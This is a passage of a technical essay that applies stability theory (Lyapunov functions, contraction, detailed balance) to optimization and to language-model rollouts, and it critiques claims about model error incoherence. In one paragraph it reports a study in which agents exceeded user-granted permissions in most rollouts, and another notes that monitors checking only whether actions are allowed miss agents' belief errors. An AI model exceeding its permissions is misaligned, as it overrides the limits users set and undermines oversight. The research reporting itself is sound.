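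Without convexity, gradient descent still finds a nearly flat spot at a dimension-free rate, because each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). If the loss starts at Δ above its lowest value, the gradient's norm can exceed ε on at most 2LΔ/ε² steps. With L = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 steps. But the flat spot may be a saddle point or a poor local minimum, so the result guarantees only that the system slows down somewhere.

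### Polynomial systems

If V and the system's equations are polynomials, then so is dV/dt, and Lyapunov's test involves checking whether certain polynomials are ever negative. According to *Sum of squares certificates for stability of planar, homogeneous, and switched systems* (2018), even checking a given V of degree four or more is NP-hard. Engineers therefore often use a stricter test, checking whether each polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials, which would prove that it is never negative.

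Writing a polynomial of degree four as a sum of squares means writing it as mᵀQm, where m lists every product of at most two variables and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Finding Q is a convex problem. The matrix has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 rows, or 66 for d = 10 and 1,326 for d = 50. Its size grows polynomially in d only if the degree is fixed, and it grows faster for higher degrees. For degree six, the matrix has 286 rows for d = 10 and 23,426 for d = 50.

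The test can miss valid certificates. The polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, but it isn't a sum of squares. A stable system may also have no polynomial Lyapunov function to find, as with Liu and Fitzsimmons's cubic flow. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) gives a simpler example, with just one nonlinear term:

dx/dt = −x + xy,  dy/dt = −y

From the state (1, 10), x climbs to about 810 before it decays, and from (1, 20) it climbs to almost 9 million. Since V can't rise along a trajectory, the starting value of a polynomial V would have to grow exponentially with the starting y, which is impossible. The function ln(1 + x²) + y² works because the logarithm turns the exponential growth of x into linear growth.

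Restricting the test to a bounded region often helps. The same paper cites a theorem by Matthew Peet that a polynomial V exists on such a region if the system converges exponentially near its equilibrium. Some condition like this is necessary. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) presents a stable system in the plane that has no polynomial Lyapunov function even in a tiny neighborhood of the equilibrium.

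### Building large systems from small parts

Many large systems fit none of these classes but consist of small parts. Take two parts with one coordinate each:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + ax₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + bx₁

Each part is stable alone. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, warn that connecting stable systems doesn't in general give a stable system, and here a = b = 2 makes both coordinates grow without limit. The pair is stable exactly when ab < 1, and an engineer can ensure this in several ways:

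- With no connection (a = b = 0), the parts run in parallel, and the pair contracts at the rate of the slower part.
- With a connection in one direction only (b = 0), the parts run in series, and the pair is stable however large a is.
- With weak connections, a disturbance shrinks each time it goes around the loop. This is a small-gain condition.
- With opposed connections (b = −a), the interaction only rotates the state, as in May's model, and the pair contracts at a rate of 1 at any strength of connection.

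Kozachkov and colleagues generalize the opposed connections to any number of contracting parts, each with its own metric. A combination that contracts can serve as a single part of a larger one, so the construction can repeat indefinitely. They built recurrent neural networks this way and trained them to classify images shown one pixel at a time. In one version, they fixed the connections within each part and trained only those between parts. Their networks set a record among recurrent networks with a stability guarantee. Tabareau and Slotine's *Notes on Contraction Theory* derives further combinations that preserve contraction.

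For weak connections among r parts, Gokhale, Davydov and Bullo (2023), in *Contractivity of Distributed Optimization and Nash Seeking Dynamics*, state a general rule. Let part i contract at a rate cᵢ when the others are held still, and let γᵢⱼ bound how much a unit change in part j changes the velocity of part i. Put the numbers −cᵢ on the diagonal of an r × r matrix and the numbers γᵢⱼ elsewhere. If this matrix is stable, the whole system contracts. Because the γᵢⱼ are never negative, the matrix describes a positive system, so r inequalities are enough to check it:

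cᵢξᵢ > sum of γᵢⱼξⱼ over the other parts j

A system of 1,000 parts with ten coordinates each has 10,000 coordinates, but testing it requires only 1,000 such inequalities, plus a check of each part. The rule doesn't include the direction of each influence, so the strongly opposed pair above would fail it despite being stable.

Most of these rules make the system settle at a single equilibrium. Angeli, Martini and colleagues (2024), in *A small-gain criterion for 2-contraction of large scale interconnected systems*, derive a small-gain rule for networks with several equilibria. Ordinary contraction requires lengths to shrink, but this rule requires small areas to shrink, which allows more than one equilibrium while ruling out endless cycles.

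### Errors that grow along a chain

A series combination always settles down, but a disturbance can still grow as it passes from part to part. Suppose each part contracts at a rate of 1, receives g times the error of the part before it, and also experiences a steady push of size 1. The error of the n-th part settles at

1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹

With g = 0.9, the error never exceeds 10. With g = 1.1, it grows exponentially with the number of parts and reaches about 1,160 at the fiftieth, even though the number of conditions for stability grows only linearly.

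Traffic engineers know this problem from lines of cars, in which one driver's light braking can become a complete stop farther back. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, prevent it with a vector Lyapunov function, which is a list of functions, one for each vehicle. At every step they require

next Vᵢ ≤ sum of γᵢⱼVⱼ over vehicle i and its neighbors + ψ·(disturbance on i)

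where the weights γᵢⱼ for each vehicle add up to at most 1 − ε. The largest of the Vᵢ then shrinks by at least a fraction ε per step, apart from the disturbance. It eventually falls to about ψ/ε times the largest disturbance or less, however many vehicles there are.

They trained neural networks to serve as the functions Vᵢ and used a formal verifier to check them. Training and checking took about 1,770 seconds for a line of ten vehicles and exceeded their four-hour limit for fifty. But vehicles with the same dynamics and the same pattern of neighbors can share one function, so only one vehicle of each kind needs checking. With sharing, ten and fifty vehicles both took about 1,100 seconds. In a test with large, slow speed changes, the original controller amplified the changes by a factor of up to 4.6 between neighboring vehicles, while the verified controller slightly reduced them.

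The checks still take a lot of computation if each vehicle has many neighbors. To allow for errors in a learned model of the dynamics, the method uses a grid over one vehicle's state, its neighbors' states and the disturbance. That grid grows exponentially with the number of neighbors, though not with the length of the line. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) extends the approach to vehicles that receive information late.

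### Neural networks as Lyapunov functions

Under a small-gain condition, a large system can have a Lyapunov function that is a sum of separate functions, each depending on only one part. Grüne (2020), in *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks*, proved that this makes such functions cheap to represent. To approximate an arbitrary smooth function of d variables to within ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ neurons if only its first derivatives are bounded. For a sum over parts with at most q coordinates each, the number is of order

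d^(q+1) · ε^(−q)

With d = 100, q = 2 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, this is 10⁸ neurons, compared with 10¹⁰⁰ for the arbitrary function. The number of neurons grows polynomially in d but exponentially in q, the dimension of the largest part.

An extra layer can learn a linear change of coordinates that separates the parts, so they don't have to be known in advance. Grüne tested this on a ten-dimensional system made of five weakly connected pairs, with the coordinates scrambled by a random matrix. A network with 2,671 parameters learned a suitable V in 266 seconds on a laptop. V met the required inequalities to within a small tolerance at all 400,000 sample points, but in ten dimensions that is fewer than four points per axis. Grüne notes that a rigorous check in high dimensions would need new methods.

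The result also depends on how fast V is required to fall. On a two-dimensional example, training succeeded when V had to fall at a rate of at least ‖x‖², but failed when V had to fall at exactly that rate. Requiring the exact rate makes V equal to the remaining cost, which need not split into separate parts even when some other Lyapunov function does.

In *Separable Approximations of Optimal Value Functions and Their Representation by Neural Networks*, Sperl, Saluzzi and colleagues (2025) show that if the influence between two parts decays with the number of links between them, the remaining cost V nearly splits into a sum of functions that each depend on one neighborhood. If the decay is fast enough compared with the growth of the neighborhoods, the approximation error depends on the neighborhood's radius but not on the number of parts.

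One test of the idea used a linear control problem with 200 coordinates in a row, each connected only to its neighbors. A network built from overlapping neighborhoods reached a mean squared error of 0.0009 after 110 passes through the training data. An ordinary network with about ten times as many parameters still had an error of 0.47 after 1,000 passes. When every coordinate affected every other, both networks failed, and the one built from neighborhoods did far worse.

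This is good evidence that the right structure makes training easier, but it doesn't show that the network can replace solving the problem, because the training data came from the exact V. For a linear problem, V has only 20,100 unknowns, about half the number of parameters in the smaller network. *Convexity and strict convexity for compositional neural networks in high-dimensional optimal control* (2025) relaxes the convexity conditions under which networks can represent optimal controls without exponential growth.

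### A search over 100 bits

The same contrast appears in a discrete search. A string of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and one of them is the target. At each step, the search flips one random bit and keeps the change unless the score drops. Suppose first that the score is the number of correct bits, and that all 100 start out wrong. This is the coupon collector's problem again, as *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) explains, with wrong bits in place of missing colors. With k bits wrong, the next improvement takes 100/k steps on average, so the expected total is

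100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519 steps

Now suppose that the score is 1 for the target and 0 for every other string. The search then keeps every flip until it hits the target. *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (2024) describes this as an unbiased random walk. The walk takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps on average. Even a search that never repeated a string would need, on average, half of 2¹⁰⁰ trials.

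The two problems have the same state space, target and possible moves, and in both the searcher lacks 100 bits of information. With the graded score, the searcher learns at each step whether one particular bit is right, while with the other score, a failed trial rules out just one of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings.

Between these extremes, the score could count the blocks of bits that are entirely correct:

| Bits per block | Number of blocks | Average steps, starting with every bit wrong |
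|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 519 |
| 10 | 10 | About 35,000 |
| 20 | 5 | About 13 million |
| 100 | 1 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The time grows exponentially with the size of the largest block, as Grüne's bound does with the size of the largest part. With blocks of ten bits, doubling the length of the string to 200 bits would raise the average to only about 85,000 steps.

### Effective dimension

A system's trajectories may also end up on a set of much lower dimension than its state space. As the system moves, a tiny ball of states stretches in some directions and shrinks in others, at average exponential rates called the Lyapunov exponents. The attractor dimension, which measures the dimension of the set, is the dimension of a ball whose volume neither grows nor shrinks on average. If the exponents are 0.2, 0 and −0.8, the ball's area in the first two directions grows at a rate of 0.2. A quarter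 of the third dimension cancels that growth, so the attractor dimension is 2.25.

Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, calculated it for networks of N units with random connections:

dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + sum of Jᵢⱼ·tanh(hⱼ) over the other units j

Large networks of this kind become chaotic when their connections are stronger than the stability threshold in May's model. With 1,000 units, the attractor dimension rose with connection strength and peaked at less than 10% of the number of units. Input that varied over time could reduce the dimension drastically, while updating the units in discrete jumps raised it.

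This is a large reduction, but the difficulty still grows exponentially because the attractor dimension grew in proportion to N. A grid over 100 dimensions is as impossible to store as one over 1,000. Exponential growth would disappear only if the effective dimension stayed nearly constant as the system grew.

The result also depends on how dimension is defined. Neuroscientists often count the principal components that capture most of the variation in activity. Engelken and colleagues found that this count differed strongly between the units' inputs and their outputs. This count can be higher or lower than the attractor dimension, which doesn't change under a smooth change of coordinates.

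The number of directions in which deviations don't die out by themselves is more relevant to how hard a goal is to reach than either of these numbers. A million separate balls in oil have an attractor of dimension zero, while a chaotic network with a 90-dimensional attractor isn't heading for any particular state. If only ten of a system's 1,000 coordinates need active control, an engineer may be able to design a controller for those ten alone, provided that the other 990 react only weakly to it.

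### What sets the difficulty

A system made of small parts can still be hard. In Ahmadi's hardness proof, each clause involves only three of the puzzle's variables, but the clauses overlap. Changing a variable to satisfy one clause can break another, so all the variables may have to be chosen together. Small-gain conditions exclude this kind of strong circular influence. But strong influence doesn't always make a system hard. A stable linear system in which every coordinate affects every other still needs only d(d + 1)/2 unknowns.

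The difficulty seems to depend mainly on the size of the largest group of coordinates that has to be handled together and on how much a check or trial at one state of that group reveals about its other states. If it reveals almost nothing, the work grows exponentially with the size of the group. If the group is linear or the loss is convex, a little local information reveals much more. Dimension matters insofar as it makes such groups larger, weakens the signal or lets errors build up along a chain.

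Hägele and colleagues' exponential claim therefore needs the further premise that larger AI models have to get larger groups of coordinates right at once, with little guidance from partial success. They don't argue for this premise in their paper or their blog post. It may well hold for some kinds of training. Rewarding a model only for fully completing a long task, when it almost never does, is close to the search for a single string. Rewarding intermediate steps, or letting the model practice on easier versions of the task, makes training more like the search with a graded score.

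## What kind of dynamical system is a language model rollout?

Training a language model can be more like the search for a single string or more like the search with a graded score, depending partly on how we define the model's state and score. Researchers have defined the state of a rollout in several ways, and some of their results follow from the choice of definition alone.

### The state of a rollout

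A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it draws one token from these probabilities and appends it:

next text = present text + one token drawn from p(token | present text)

The model's weights stay fixed during a rollout, so the text so far determines the probabilities of the next token. To save time, the software usually stores some of the network's activations, which are the intermediate numbers of its calculation. These add nothing to the state, because the network could recompute them from the text. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the update rule is deterministic.

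For an agent, meaning a model whose outputs trigger actions such as running a command, the state includes the environment as well as the text. The text may record that the agent deleted a file, but what the next command returns depends on the disk. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) lists parts of the environment that are easy to forget, such as the registry that links tool names to programs, the rules that start a program when some event occurs, and stored memory. These can outlast a session even though the model keeps nothing between calls.

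The dimension of this state space isn't obvious. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and if each token is a coordinate, the number of coordinates rises during the run. A larger model with the same vocabulary and length limit has the same set of possible texts, so Hägele and colleagues' remark that the effective state space expands as models grow requires another notion of dimension, such as the number of activations.

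*Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses activations and treats a chain of reasoning as the path of a single vector that represents the latest step. The network also attends to earlier text, so the same vector can lead to different next steps after different histories. The paper allows for this by letting the rule for moving from one vector to the next change over time, which means the vector alone is not a complete state.

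### Progress that every rollout makes

A text that only gets longer never returns to an earlier state. If the software stops the run at N tokens, then

V = N − number of tokens so far

falls by exactly 1 at every step and is zero at the limit. V is a Lyapunov function for every model and every prompt. A model that proves a theorem and a model that repeats one word forever descend it at the same speed, so it says nothing about goals. Its target set also fails Flint's requirement of being small, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 the full-length texts outnumber all the shorter ones by about 100,000 to one.

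*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves that a loop that repeatedly drafts and criticizes a text halts within a fixed number of rounds, whatever the drafts contain. The proof uses only a counter that goes up by one each round. The paper describes this guarantee as "termination, not contraction". The theorem replaces a discarded claim that the drafts contract.

Texts can recur if the model drops the oldest token whenever its window is full. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves that such a process has a single stationary distribution, so the probability of each possible window eventually stops depending on the prompt, even if two rollouts started with opposite instructions. Reaching that point takes more steps for larger windows. A claim that a rollout pursues a goal from its prompt therefore has to be about a limited span of time.

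The direction of the text is also a poor sign of purpose. To measure how irreversible a rollout is, one could compare its probability with that of the same tokens in reverse, as physicists do for other processes. But *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) points out that "This is a book" becomes "book a is This", which is extremely improbable only because it is ungrammatical. The paper suggests reversing the order of larger blocks while keeping the word order within each block.

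A useful analysis therefore needs a coarser state, such as the current draft, the latest formula or the contents of a database. Ideally, this coarse state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Several experiments do this by giving the model only a fixed instruction and its latest output in each round. The analysis also needs a measure of progress that is chosen in advance and comes from the task, which rules out the token count.

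### Detailed balance

In December 2025, physicists reported a test of whether loops of this kind have something like a potential, a single number per state that tends to fall. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, looked for a property called detailed balance. Suppose that a loop runs for a long time and spends a share π(f) of it in state f. Detailed balance holds if every pair of states f and g exchanges equal traffic in both directions:

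π(f)·P(f → g) = π(g)·P(g → f)

A system moves around a ring of three states. At each step it goes clockwise with probability 0.6, counterclockwise with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays where it is. It spends a third of its time in each state, but it moves clockwise three times as often as counterclockwise. Detailed balance rules out this kind of net circulation.

If detailed balance holds, one potential V accounts for the odds of every move against its reverse:

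ln[P(f → g)/P(g → f)] = V(f) − V(g)

A move to lower V is then more probable than the move back. The differences in V add up to zero around any closed loop of states, so an experimenter can test detailed balance without first finding V.

For a ball in oil that receives uniform random pushes, detailed balance holds if and only if the underlying field is a gradient flow. Like the symmetry condition for gradient flows, detailed balance is a set of exact equations, so an experiment can show only that a system comes close to satisfying them. If n states all connect to each other, there are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent loops to check, or 4,851 for n = 100.

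Detailed balance also doesn't imply progress. A walker on a ring who steps left or right with equal probability satisfies it with a constant V. Once any system with detailed balance reaches its long-run distribution, it moves between any two states equally often in each direction, so V rises as often as it falls.

Song and colleagues first used a word game. The model is given a word whose letters add up to 100 when A counts as 1 and Z as 26, such as WIZARDS, and must answer with another. Across 20,000 answers each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 5 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 13, and GPT-5 Nano gave 645.

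Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered ATTITUDE all 3,500 times it was given PERSONAL, but answered PERSONAL only 31 of the 3,542 times it was given ATTITUDE. The potential of PERSONAL is therefore higher than that of ATTITUDE by ln 114, or about 4.7. These answers can't test detailed balance, because the other words Claude kept returning to had transitions only to and from ATTITUDE, so there was no loop around which a net flow could circulate.

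GPT-5 Nano's answers do allow a test, because they contain 140 triplets of words in which moves were observed in both directions between every pair. For these triplets, the probability of going around the loop in one direction matched the probability of going around in the other to within roughly the sampling error.

The second experiment used an agent that draws on several models and prompts to propose formulas that fit a set of data. It made 50,228 recorded transitions among 7,484 formulas. Song and colleagues fitted a value of V to each formula by minimizing a penalty that is largest for uphill moves. The differences in V had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured log ratios.

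In control experiments, scrambling the destinations of the agent's moves and refitting V reduced the correlation to about zero, while simulated data that obeyed detailed balance by construction gave 0.97. In the word game, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.77, between controls of 0.15 and 0.90. Two agents whose states were meaningless strings of random numbers scored only 0.37 and 0.43. The regularity therefore seems to be real, at least when the states have meaning.

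But the correlation covers only the pairs of formulas with observed moves in both directions, which are about 7% of the connected pairs. For the others, the data could only show whether the missing reverse move was about as rare as V predicts.

Song and colleagues then searched for an explicit expression for V, based on features such as a formula's complexity and whether it is valid. The best one had 49 parameters. Its value fell in 69.56% of 9,769 transitions with a probability above 0.05, rose in 25.83% and stayed the same in the rest.

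V clearly falls more often than it rises, but this doesn't establish the drift condition. The count leaves out the size of each change, and many of the rises could come from the same few states. Some of the imbalance also comes from the method, because the search rewarded expressions for V that decreased along the agent's moves, and keeping only probable moves favors the downhill direction of each pair.

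A potential fitted afterwards also needn't measure success. The V that Song and colleagues fitted describes what the models tend to write. In the word game, every state is already a correct answer, so moving from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE doesn't improve the answer. In the formula task, Song and colleagues note that formulas with a low potential may not fit the data any better.

They also suggest that models may have learned potentials rather than sets of rules or strategies. The data can't settle this, because detailed balance is a property of transition probabilities, and many different mechanisms could produce the same probabilities. The results do support the narrower conclusion that, in these loops, the models' preferences between pairs of meaningful states mostly fit a single ranking, with little tendency to cycle.

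### Loops that settle, wander or alternate

The instruction can affect a rollout's dynamics more than the model does. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran one small model for 50 rounds with two different instructions, starting from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." One instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping its meaning, and the other was to summarize it and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

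Tacheny compared sentences by a similarity score calibrated to human judgments. Under the rewriting prompt, successive sentences scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original leveled off near 0.75. Under the negation prompt, successive sentences mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2. An algorithm for detecting stretches of similar sentences found five, two or one under the rewriting prompt, depending on how much variation it allowed within a stretch, and none under the negation prompt.

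Tacheny calls the rewriting loop "contractive", which would mean that loops started from different sentences approach each other. The experiment used only one starting sentence, so it shows only that the loop settled. If loops from different sentences did converge, that would suggest the model was losing their meaning, which the prompt says to preserve. The other loop's wandering isn't a failure, because its prompt demands a reversal at every round and a model that follows it has to keep moving.

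Some loops alternate between two clusters of outputs. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds, starting from 1,000 English sentences. Each paraphrase tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier, so the odd rounds formed one cluster and the even rounds another. The researchers had expected the paraphrases to become more varied.

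They scored this as 1 minus the average edit distance between paraphrases two rounds apart, so an exact two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81, and the other models ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to at least 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A loop that stopped changing would also score 1, but comparing odd and even rounds rules that out.

The cycles persisted when Wang and colleagues switched between four models, picked prompts at random and raised the temperature. When they edited 5% of the text after each round, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Part of the effect comes from their procedure of generating ten candidates per round and keeping the most probable one, since choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

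These loops nearly meet Flint's definition of an optimizing system, since they move from many starting texts to a small set of forms and tend to return to it after a disturbance. But the alternation is an attractor outside the intended target set, because nobody asked for it and it works against anyone who wants varied paraphrases.

A two-step cycle is compatible with detailed balance, because transitions between the two states are equally frequent in both directions. In the word game, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up alternating between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE. A one-way cycle of three states would violate detailed balance. Wang and colleagues produced three-step cycles by showing the model its previous paraphrase along with the current text and requiring the new paraphrase to differ from both. Song and colleagues' loops may therefore lack circulation because they keep so little history.

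### Drift in long conversations

In an ordinary conversation the whole history stays in the text, and many people expect errors to pile up. Researchers call a gradual departure from the original instructions "drift", which is unrelated to the drift condition. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured drift as the divergence between a model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for behavior consistent with the goal.

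In one task the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user increasingly pushed for something more conversational. Over eight turns the divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing. To find out whether something was pulling it back, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line:

change in D by the next turn = a + b·D

where D is the present divergence. If b is negative, a high divergence tends to fall, and they read this as a restoring force around an equilibrium at −a/b.

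The fitted slopes for two Llama models ranged from −1.0 to −2.4, but these values don't establish a restoring force. The slope would be −1 if D were an independent random number at every turn, and with only eight turns, even a random walk usually gives a negative slope. A slope of −2.4 would mean that a deviation changes sign and grows by about 40% every turn, which is unstable. The data are evidence against fast growth over a few turns, but they can't show that the divergence would stay bounded in a long conversation.

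Reminding the model of its goal helped overall. In simulated customer-service conversations, two reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised quality scores from another model by 16% to 27%. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for the smaller Llama model from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the larger one from 14.8 to 15.7. Dongre and colleagues present their equations as a way to interpret the data, not as a proof. They acknowledge that they tested few models and that GPT-4.1 is an imperfect reference.

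Whether drift can reverse itself depends partly on how researchers define it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts drift as positive only once the model has committed to a meaning from which it can't recover the intended one. Under that definition, drift can only accumulate unless an outside checker resets it.

Failures can also be consistent without any accumulation. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceed the permissions a user gave them, with four rollouts per task. Three models exceeded them in more than half of all rollouts. On tasks where one of these models overstepped at least once, it overstepped in 83% to 86% of rollouts on average. Random sampling therefore explains little of this failure, and its error incoherence must be low.

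### Error cascades

A study from September 2026 comes closer to the measurement the drift condition requires, because it measures error against a known true state using rules fixed in advance. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, used an agent's log to reconstruct what the agent took to be true about its task, such as which orders it had already changed. They compared this with the test environment's records and calculated an error between 0 and 1 for each step. A cascade is a run of consecutive steps with errors above a set threshold.

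In simulated retail tasks, the agents' errors came in clusters. A statistical model with independent errors at the same average rate produced too few long cascades of errors, and a model with two states, "in error" and "not in error", did better. To illustrate, if an error starts with probability 0.05 after a correct step and persists with probability 0.8 from one step to the next, the agent is in error 20% of the time and the average cascade lasts 5 steps. With independent errors at the same 20% rate, the average would be only 1.25 steps. Song and Cai ran the agents at temperature zero, so random sampling did not cause the clusters.

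An agent can keep taking valid actions after it has lost track of the task. Song and Cai scored each action as valid (1) or invalid (0) and subtracted the accuracy of the agent's picture of the task. In one set of general-assistant tasks, this gap reached 0.857 at the steps where the agent drew intermediate conclusions. A monitor that checks only whether each action is allowed would miss most of these errors.

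In some settings, such as simulated household tasks, agents recovered quickly from mistaken beliefs, but they often abandoned correct ones too. Both kinds of belief were shallow basins of attraction, so agents could easily be pushed out of a correct belief.

The paper interprets its results through theories of avalanches and weak chaos, but the evidence for this interpretation is weaker. Longer tasks had larger cascades, but cascades also have more room to grow in a longer task. Errors stayed bounded, but this is weak evidence because the measure can't exceed 1. When the experimenters deliberately stressed an agent in a puzzle, the amount of stress predicted collapse almost perfectly, with a score of 0.979 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stress that arose naturally in the retail tasks scored only 0.616, and task difficulty predicted failure about as well. Song and Cai conclude that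 their evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime.

### Conditions that nobody has checked

Several papers apply theorems from control theory to language models by assuming that the theorems' conditions hold. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of models that help control machines and networks, treats the model's error as an outside disturbance. The bounds from contraction analysis then apply only if someone establishes an upper limit on that error.

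*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) analyzes a four-stage loop in which a model writes a program and a verifier checks it. If each attempt completes the current stage with probability δ, the expected number of attempts to finish all four stages is 4/δ, or 8 when δ = 0.5. This is the additive drift theorem with V as the number of remaining stages. The paper leaves measuring δ on real models to future work and warns that δ may change as the context window fills up.

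Li and colleagues derive a limit on how long a chain of reasoning can remain reliable. If deviations grow by a factor of e^λ per step, each step adds noise of variance σ², and the tolerable total is Ψ, the limit is about

(1/(2λ))·ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

If the error grows 10% per step and the tolerance is 100σ², the error stays within tolerance for 16 steps, compared with 100 without growth. The growth rate depends on the eigenvalues of a very large matrix, which take too much computation to calculate during a run, so Li and colleagues estimate it from how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. When the estimated error gets too high, their method summarizes the reasoning so far and restarts from the summary. It succeeded on 76.4% of a set of long-context tasks, three times the rate of one earlier method. This result supports restarting from summaries, but it doesn't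 confirm the growth rate.

*Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (Nagaraj, 2026) studies several models that keep updating their weights and influence one another. The state is the weights, not the text. Nagaraj proves that each model can look stable on its own while the group is unstable, and derives the strength of influence at which this happens. The proof assumes that each model's state is pulled toward zero in proportion to its size. Nagaraj acknowledges that setting all of a real model's weights to zero would destroy it, and proposes applying the theory to some summary of the weights instead. Nagaraj also notes that the paper's simulations don't test this on any trained network.

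Tacheny writes that the conditions behind the classical stability theorems "cannot be verified for prompt-driven text transformations". This is true of conditions that must hold for every possible text. The drift condition on a small set of coarse states is easier to test, because an experimenter can restart the model from the same state many times and average the change in V. If V moves up or down by about 1 per step and falls by 0.2 on average, as for the walker with a 60% chance of stepping right, 100 restarts give a standard error of about 0.1. Restarting 100 times from each of GPT-5 Nano's 645 words would take 64,500 answers, about three times as many as Song and colleagues collected. The test gives no guarantee for states that nobody has sampled, and a deployed agent constantly encounters such states.

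## What do experiments on model errors show about optimization?

Hägele and colleagues ran language models many times on the same tasks and mostly compared the final results. Testing the drift condition would mean comparing the progress made at each step, so their measurements are only indirect evidence of what happens within a run.

### Error incoherence

If a model attempts the same task many times, its average squared error splits into two parts:

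error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the right one. The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. For a set of tasks,

error incoherence = (sum of the variances) / (sum of the errors)

Suppose the right answer is 10 and four runs give 12, 14, 12 and 14. The average answer is 13, so the bias² is 9, the variance is 1 and the incoherence is 1/10. If four runs on a second question with the same right answer give 7, 13, 7 and 13, the bias is zero, the variance is 9 and the incoherence is 1. For the two questions together, the incoherence is 10/19, or 0.53.

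For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues score each test of the code as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a test in a fraction p of the runs, the error is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence for that test equals its pass rate, p. For multiple-choice questions they mainly use a logarithmic version, and they report similar trends with squared errors.

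### Small models that imitate an optimizer

One of their experiments concerns optimization directly. They trained small language models to copy an optimizer descending the loss

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

in four dimensions. The minimum is at b, and the matrix A makes the loss curve 50 times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its gentlest. The optimizer always moves straight downhill by exactly 0.005. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 of its trajectories, each 4,096 steps long, and wrote every position and step as a string of digits. They then trained models with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the step from the position.

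Each trained model then ran for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, with its own predictions determining where it went next. Bias and variance both fell as models grew, but bias fell much faster, so the remaining error became more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long, coherent sequences of actions.

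The experiment doesn't test the claim that the number of constraints grows exponentially with dimension, because the dimension was always four. The larger models had more parameters, but the system they had to imitate stayed the same.

The variance here also has a different source. It comes entirely from the different starting points, because the models always chose the most probable digit and two runs from the same start would be identical. It therefore measures incomplete contraction, not random behavior. The variance would stay at its initial value if a model never moved, and would fall to zero if the model drove every point to the same wrong place.

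Some of this spread comes from the optimizer itself. Because every step has length 0.005, at least one of any two consecutive positions must be 0.0025 or more from the minimum. The optimizer therefore keeps moving around the minimum, and runs from different starts end on different sides of it. Their average can be very close to the minimum even though no single run settles there, so nearly all of the remaining error is variance. If every run had time to arrive, a perfect copy of this optimizer would probably have an incoherence close to 1. Starts more than 10.24 units away would add further spread, since 2,048 steps are too few to reach the minimum from there.

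Incoherence could therefore rise with model size partly because larger models imitate the optimizer better. In Hägele and colleagues' example trajectories, the larger models follow the true path for longer, and in the end almost perfectly. Running the exact optimizer from the same 4,096 starting points would show how much of the variance is unavoidable.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the small models' bias comes from a lack of ability rather than a propensity to pursue something else. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the distinction confusing, because a lack of ability can cause a propensity. Another commenter defended the experiment as evidence that models learn the right target first, but left open how strong the evidence is.

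RobertM's distinction matters here because the training data contained only one goal. A small model that stops short of b has learned the steps inaccurately, and the data could not have taught it to aim elsewhere. A better test would use training data in which two goals always coincide, then separate them and measure which one the model approaches.

### A test that varies dimension

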